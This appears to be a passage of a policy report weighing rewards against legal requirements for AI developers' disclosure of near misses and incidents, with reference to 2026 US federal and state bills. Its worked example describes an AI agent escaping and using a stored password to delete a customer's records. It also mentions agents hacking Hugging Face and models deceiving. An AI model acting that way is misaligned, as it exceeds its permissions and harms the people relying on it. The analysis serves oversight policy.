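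Matrix releases the agent in July. In August, the agent uses a stored password at a customer's company and deletes records, causing a $20 million loss. The customer sues. It can't use Matrix's reports to the office, or their drafts, as evidence, but it can still demand the original test logs and the engineers' messages, and question the staff. If this evidence proves that Matrix was negligent, Matrix must pay full damages. The public account may help the customer's lawyers work out which logs to request, which is why Matrix allowed for some added legal risk. Matrix must report the August incident to stay in the scheme, but it earns nothing for doing so because its earlier fix failed.

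The following February, auditors find logs of two similar escapes that happened before March 1. They also find a message from a manager telling staff to leave those escapes out of the report. Matrix must return the $400,000 it received and loses the other $400,000. It also pays a penalty of more than $8 million, as calculated earlier. Because the company knowingly filed a false report, the customer can use that report in court. If nobody at Matrix had noticed the earlier escapes, the company could have corrected its report and kept the money.

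Some of these rules come from published proposals, and the rest are assumptions made for the example:

| Rule in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Near misses qualify, and reports omit architecture and training methods | Kolt and colleagues |
| The office can't impose fines | Assumption, based on NASA's role in aviation |
| Only participating developers receive warnings, without the reporting company's name | Kolt and colleagues |
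| First report within 72 hours, full report within 30 days | Assumption; New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for serious incidents |
| Publication after 90 days | Assumption, borrowed from the usual waiting period for outside researchers |
| Courts can't use the reports but can use logs and messages | Assumption, based on the 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks |
| $800,000 reward, with half held until an audit | Assumption |
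| No reward when an earlier fix fails | Assumption, similar to EPA's exclusion of repeated violations |
| Auditors compare reports with internal records | Brundage and colleagues |
| Legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting | Kolt and colleagues |
| Size of the penalty, repayment of the reward and loss of court protection | Assumption |

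## Should disclosure be rewarded or required?

In the last example, the government offers Matrix $800,000 for a near-miss report that it could instead require by law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that proposed a safety tax credit in March 2025, has since moved toward requirements. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI law, would require developers to disclose how far they have automated their own research, without offering them a safe harbor in return. Arbel, who proposed the medal and the credit for buyers, still argues for rewards.

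### The case for rewards

Arbel wrote in April 2026 that the United States had little organized political support for mandates. He argued that tax credits face less resistance because they impose no compliance costs and don't require senators to restrict American companies.

Rewards may also bring out information that no regulator would think to request. A reporting law covers only the dangers its drafters thought to list. The state laws, for example, did not cover OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. A reward could cover any failure whose disclosure would help other developers avoid it. Arbel notes that AI companies hold "countless pockets of local knowledge" unknown to regulators in Washington, and hopes that rewards would encourage a culture in which staff act on it.

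Arbel also thinks nobody yet knows enough to write good safety rules. Scores on many safety benchmarks closely track a model's capabilities, so progress in capabilities can look like progress in safety. Rewards could pay for better tests now. Courts could later treat the best practices as the "reasonable care" that negligence law requires, and legislators could write them into law. Arbel's example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard equipment in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. The example shows that good practice can come before law. But it doesn't show that governments need to pay for good practice, because Volvo was betting on customers who cared about safety, not responding to a government reward.

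### The case for requirements

A voluntary scheme misses developers that stay out, which may be the ones with the most to hide. ARI makes this argument about automated AI research, which could advance faster than regulators can update their safety rules. Evidence about this research comes from models that companies use internally and have reason to keep private, so ARI concludes that disclosure must be "mandatory and uniform". Developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of a major change, much as public companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports would contain figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research. ARI's plan partly addresses the worry about unknown dangers, because the law would set only broad categories and the regulator could fill in the details.

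A requirement also costs the government less, provided that the government can catch developers who ignore it. Reporting the near miss described in the section on why developers stay silent would cost its developer $3.5 million. The government would have to pay more than that to persuade the developer to report voluntarily. A requirement would instead need an expected penalty for silence above that amount, which means a fine of more than $35 million if the chance of detection is one in ten. California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would allow fines of $1 million per violation per day, which could reach $35 million after 35 days of silence.

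Another argument for requiring disclosure is fairness. The people a model could hurt did not agree to the risk. On this view, a developer that knows of a danger owes them a warning, and a tax incentive makes taxpayers pay the company that created the danger to give it. Desai argues similarly for strict liability, saying that the companies hoping to profit should carry the risk.

### Which is easier to pass?

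State legislation has gone against Arbel's political argument. California and New York had already enacted disclosure requirements when he made it, and Illinois followed three months later with SB 315, which requires disclosure and audits. Illinois legislators also considered SB 3444, which offered a liability shield, but that bill stalled. OpenAI testified for SB 3444 but later endorsed SB 315.

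These cases don't settle the question. SB 3444 would have taken away victims' claims, so its failure is weak evidence of how a modest tax credit would fare. The three laws that passed leave out most near misses and carry small fines. A requirement strong enough to make developers disclose embarrassing findings might meet more resistance, as SB 1047 did when California's governor vetoed it.

Arbel was writing mainly about federal policy, where neither approach has succeeded. Congress left ARI's tax credit out of its 2025 budget law, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the same bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Requirements have moved slowly too. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

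ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. According to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June 2026 plan would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach called "reverse federalism". Developers may accept a duty to disclose without payment if a single national rule saves them from having to follow several state ones.

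### Audits, fines and subsidies in one model

Tsoy's October 2026 model compares requiring and rewarding safety work, rather than disclosure. One company provides an AI model, and several competing companies build products with it, such as travel agencies that each run a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each product maker over an access fee. The product makers add their own safety training and compete for customers.

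In the main version of the model, only the product makers lose money when a chatbot gives bad advice. The provider still has some reason to make its AI safer, because product makers will pay more for it. But the fee gives the provider only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little in safety.

More safety training means fewer accidents, but each addition helps less than the last. A product maker stops when further training would cost more than it saves, so the amount it chooses depends on the cost of accidents relative to the price of training. Doubling the cost of accidents therefore improves safety as much as halving the price of training. A regulator can raise the cost of accidents with fines or lower the price of training with subsidies. It can also set a minimum safety level and audit products against it.

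Suppose a product maker spends $1 million a year on safety training, loses $1 million a year to accidents, and could halve the accidents by doubling the training. The table uses Tsoy's formula but leaves out the provider's own training and any change in the access fee.

| Policy | Safety training | Accident losses | Fines or subsidy | Product maker's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | None | $2.00 million |
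| Fines equal to accident losses | $1.41 million | $0.71 million | Pays $0.71 million | $2.83 million |
| Subsidy for half of training costs | $1.41 million | $0.71 million | Receives $0.71 million | $1.41 million |
| Audited minimum at the same safety level | $1.41 million | $0.71 million | None | $2.12 million |

Fines, an audited minimum and a subsidy each cut accidents by 29%. The fines cost the product maker $830,000 a year and the audited minimum costs it $120,000, while the subsidy leaves it $590,000 better off. The subsidy costs the government $710,000, and the minimum costs it only the price of the audits.

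The minimum looks like the best value here if the regulator sets it well. A minimum below what companies already do changes nothing, and a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid that danger because they raise profits. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of a subsidy to the provider by taxing the industry.

The model assumes perfect enforcement, so auditors always know how safe a product is. That leaves out the problem disclosure is supposed to solve. It also covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and treats all product makers as alike. The model supports requiring safety work that an auditor can measure, but it can't show whether a company would reveal a near miss the auditor doesn't know about.

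### Paying for what companies already disclose

Developers already disclose some dangers without payment, as OpenAI did with its six reports of unexpected behavior and Anthropic with its warning about Mythos. A reward open to everyone would also pay for reports like these. Suppose developers file ten near-miss reports a year without a reward, and a payment of $800,000 per report brings in five more. The government would then pay $12 million for 15 reports, or $2.4 million for each additional report.

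Payment could also make companies less willing to report for free. A developer that expects payments to start in January might hold back a report in November. Staff who report out of duty might start to see reporting as a paid service, and stop if Congress cuts the payment. There appears to be no direct evidence of either effect among AI developers.

The closest evidence comes from reduced penalties in other industries. EPA's Audit Policy often reduced penalties when companies filed reports they were already required to make, and the FAA's program let Southwest Airlines keep disclosing similar violations. Both programs made existing legal duties less strict, but neither shows that companies became less willing to report without a reward.

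### The federal proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Treatment of disclosure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a House draft from June | Required | Sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Required, with a confidential channel for incident reports | In committee; an updated version is on the way |
| Senate talks on a duty of care | Proof of reasonable precautions, if the government asks | Stalled in late September |
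| Anthropic's draft bill | The government could block a release, for which it would need information about the model | Presented to lawmakers by mid-October |
| ARI's blueprint | Required, with no penalty for a truthful disclosure alone | A proposal, not a bill |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote both House measures. The June draft followed the state laws closely, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. It also left out deception by a model. The July bill adds deception back, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The summary also lists theft of model weights and loss of control without mentioning injury.

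That change would move many near misses from voluntary to required disclosure. The Hugging Face hack would probably have counted as a loss of control, and the agent's escape in the Matrix example might have too. A requirement can cover near misses if legislators define an incident by what went wrong rather than by whether anyone was hurt. The bill would also apply its fuller duties to companies that spend heavily but earn little. A developer with $400 million in revenue doesn't have those duties in California, but it would under the bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.

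The FRONTIER Act's official summary lists no payment or liability shield for developers. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the bill would exempt auditors' assessments from public-records requests and let people correct incident reports after filing them. It would also give licensed auditors broad immunity from lawsuits. ARI would give auditors limited protection, and only while the government was examining the same risks.

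ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft would have protected them from retaliation. If employees stay silent, the government is less likely to discover a hidden incident, and even a fine of $1 million a day is a much weaker deterrent.

ARI also objects that the bill would override state safeguards, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A federal disclosure law could even reduce disclosure. The June draft would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The research group LawAI called that draft the best federal attempt so far, but wanted Congress to narrow its effect on state laws before passing it.

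LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three sponsors from each party. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on November 19, with the full text to follow. A separate House bill, introduced on June 25, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

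In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty of care, under which developers would have to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could stop a release, subject to challenge in federal court. The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

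Anthropic's draft also includes a power to block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

The power to delay or block a release gives developers a new reason to hide their worst test results. If a delay would cost Matrix $50 million, a $10 million tax credit won't persuade it to report the finding that causes the delay. ARI's rule against penalizing truthful disclosure might not help, because blocking a release is a safety measure, not a penalty. The government would have to require the results or run its own tests. Klobuchar has insisted that government experts have a role in testing.

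### Combining rewards and requirements

Congress could require reports of serious incidents and protect voluntary reports of lesser ones, as its 2022 law on cyberattacks does. Giving both kinds of report the same protection matters most for borderline events. If courts could use voluntary reports as evidence but not required ones, a company's lawyers would advise against reporting anything that might fall just below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Barring both kinds from evidence makes filing less risky for the developer.

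Paying for voluntary reports would give developers a reason to understate how serious an event was. If reporting a near miss earned $800,000 and reporting a serious incident earned nothing because the law already required it, a developer would want to describe a borderline event as a near miss. The office that receives the report should therefore classify the event, without punishing a developer that reported promptly and classified it wrongly in good faith.

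The government could also start requiring some disclosures that it once rewarded. If paid reports showed that agents often escape through stored passwords, it could make those reports compulsory and stop paying for them. This is Arbel's path from rewards to standards, and ARI's regulator would similarly raise its minimum when a developer showed that stronger safeguards were feasible. But a developer might withhold a useful finding if it expected disclosure to lead to a new duty, unless the duty would burden its rivals more.

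Federal and state requirements can also work together. Under ARI's plan, a developer that complied with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule on the same conduct if the federal rule was at least as protective, but states could still set stricter requirements. The June House draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York will give them 72 hours. The draft would probably have overridden New York's deadline, which ARI's plan would have kept in force.
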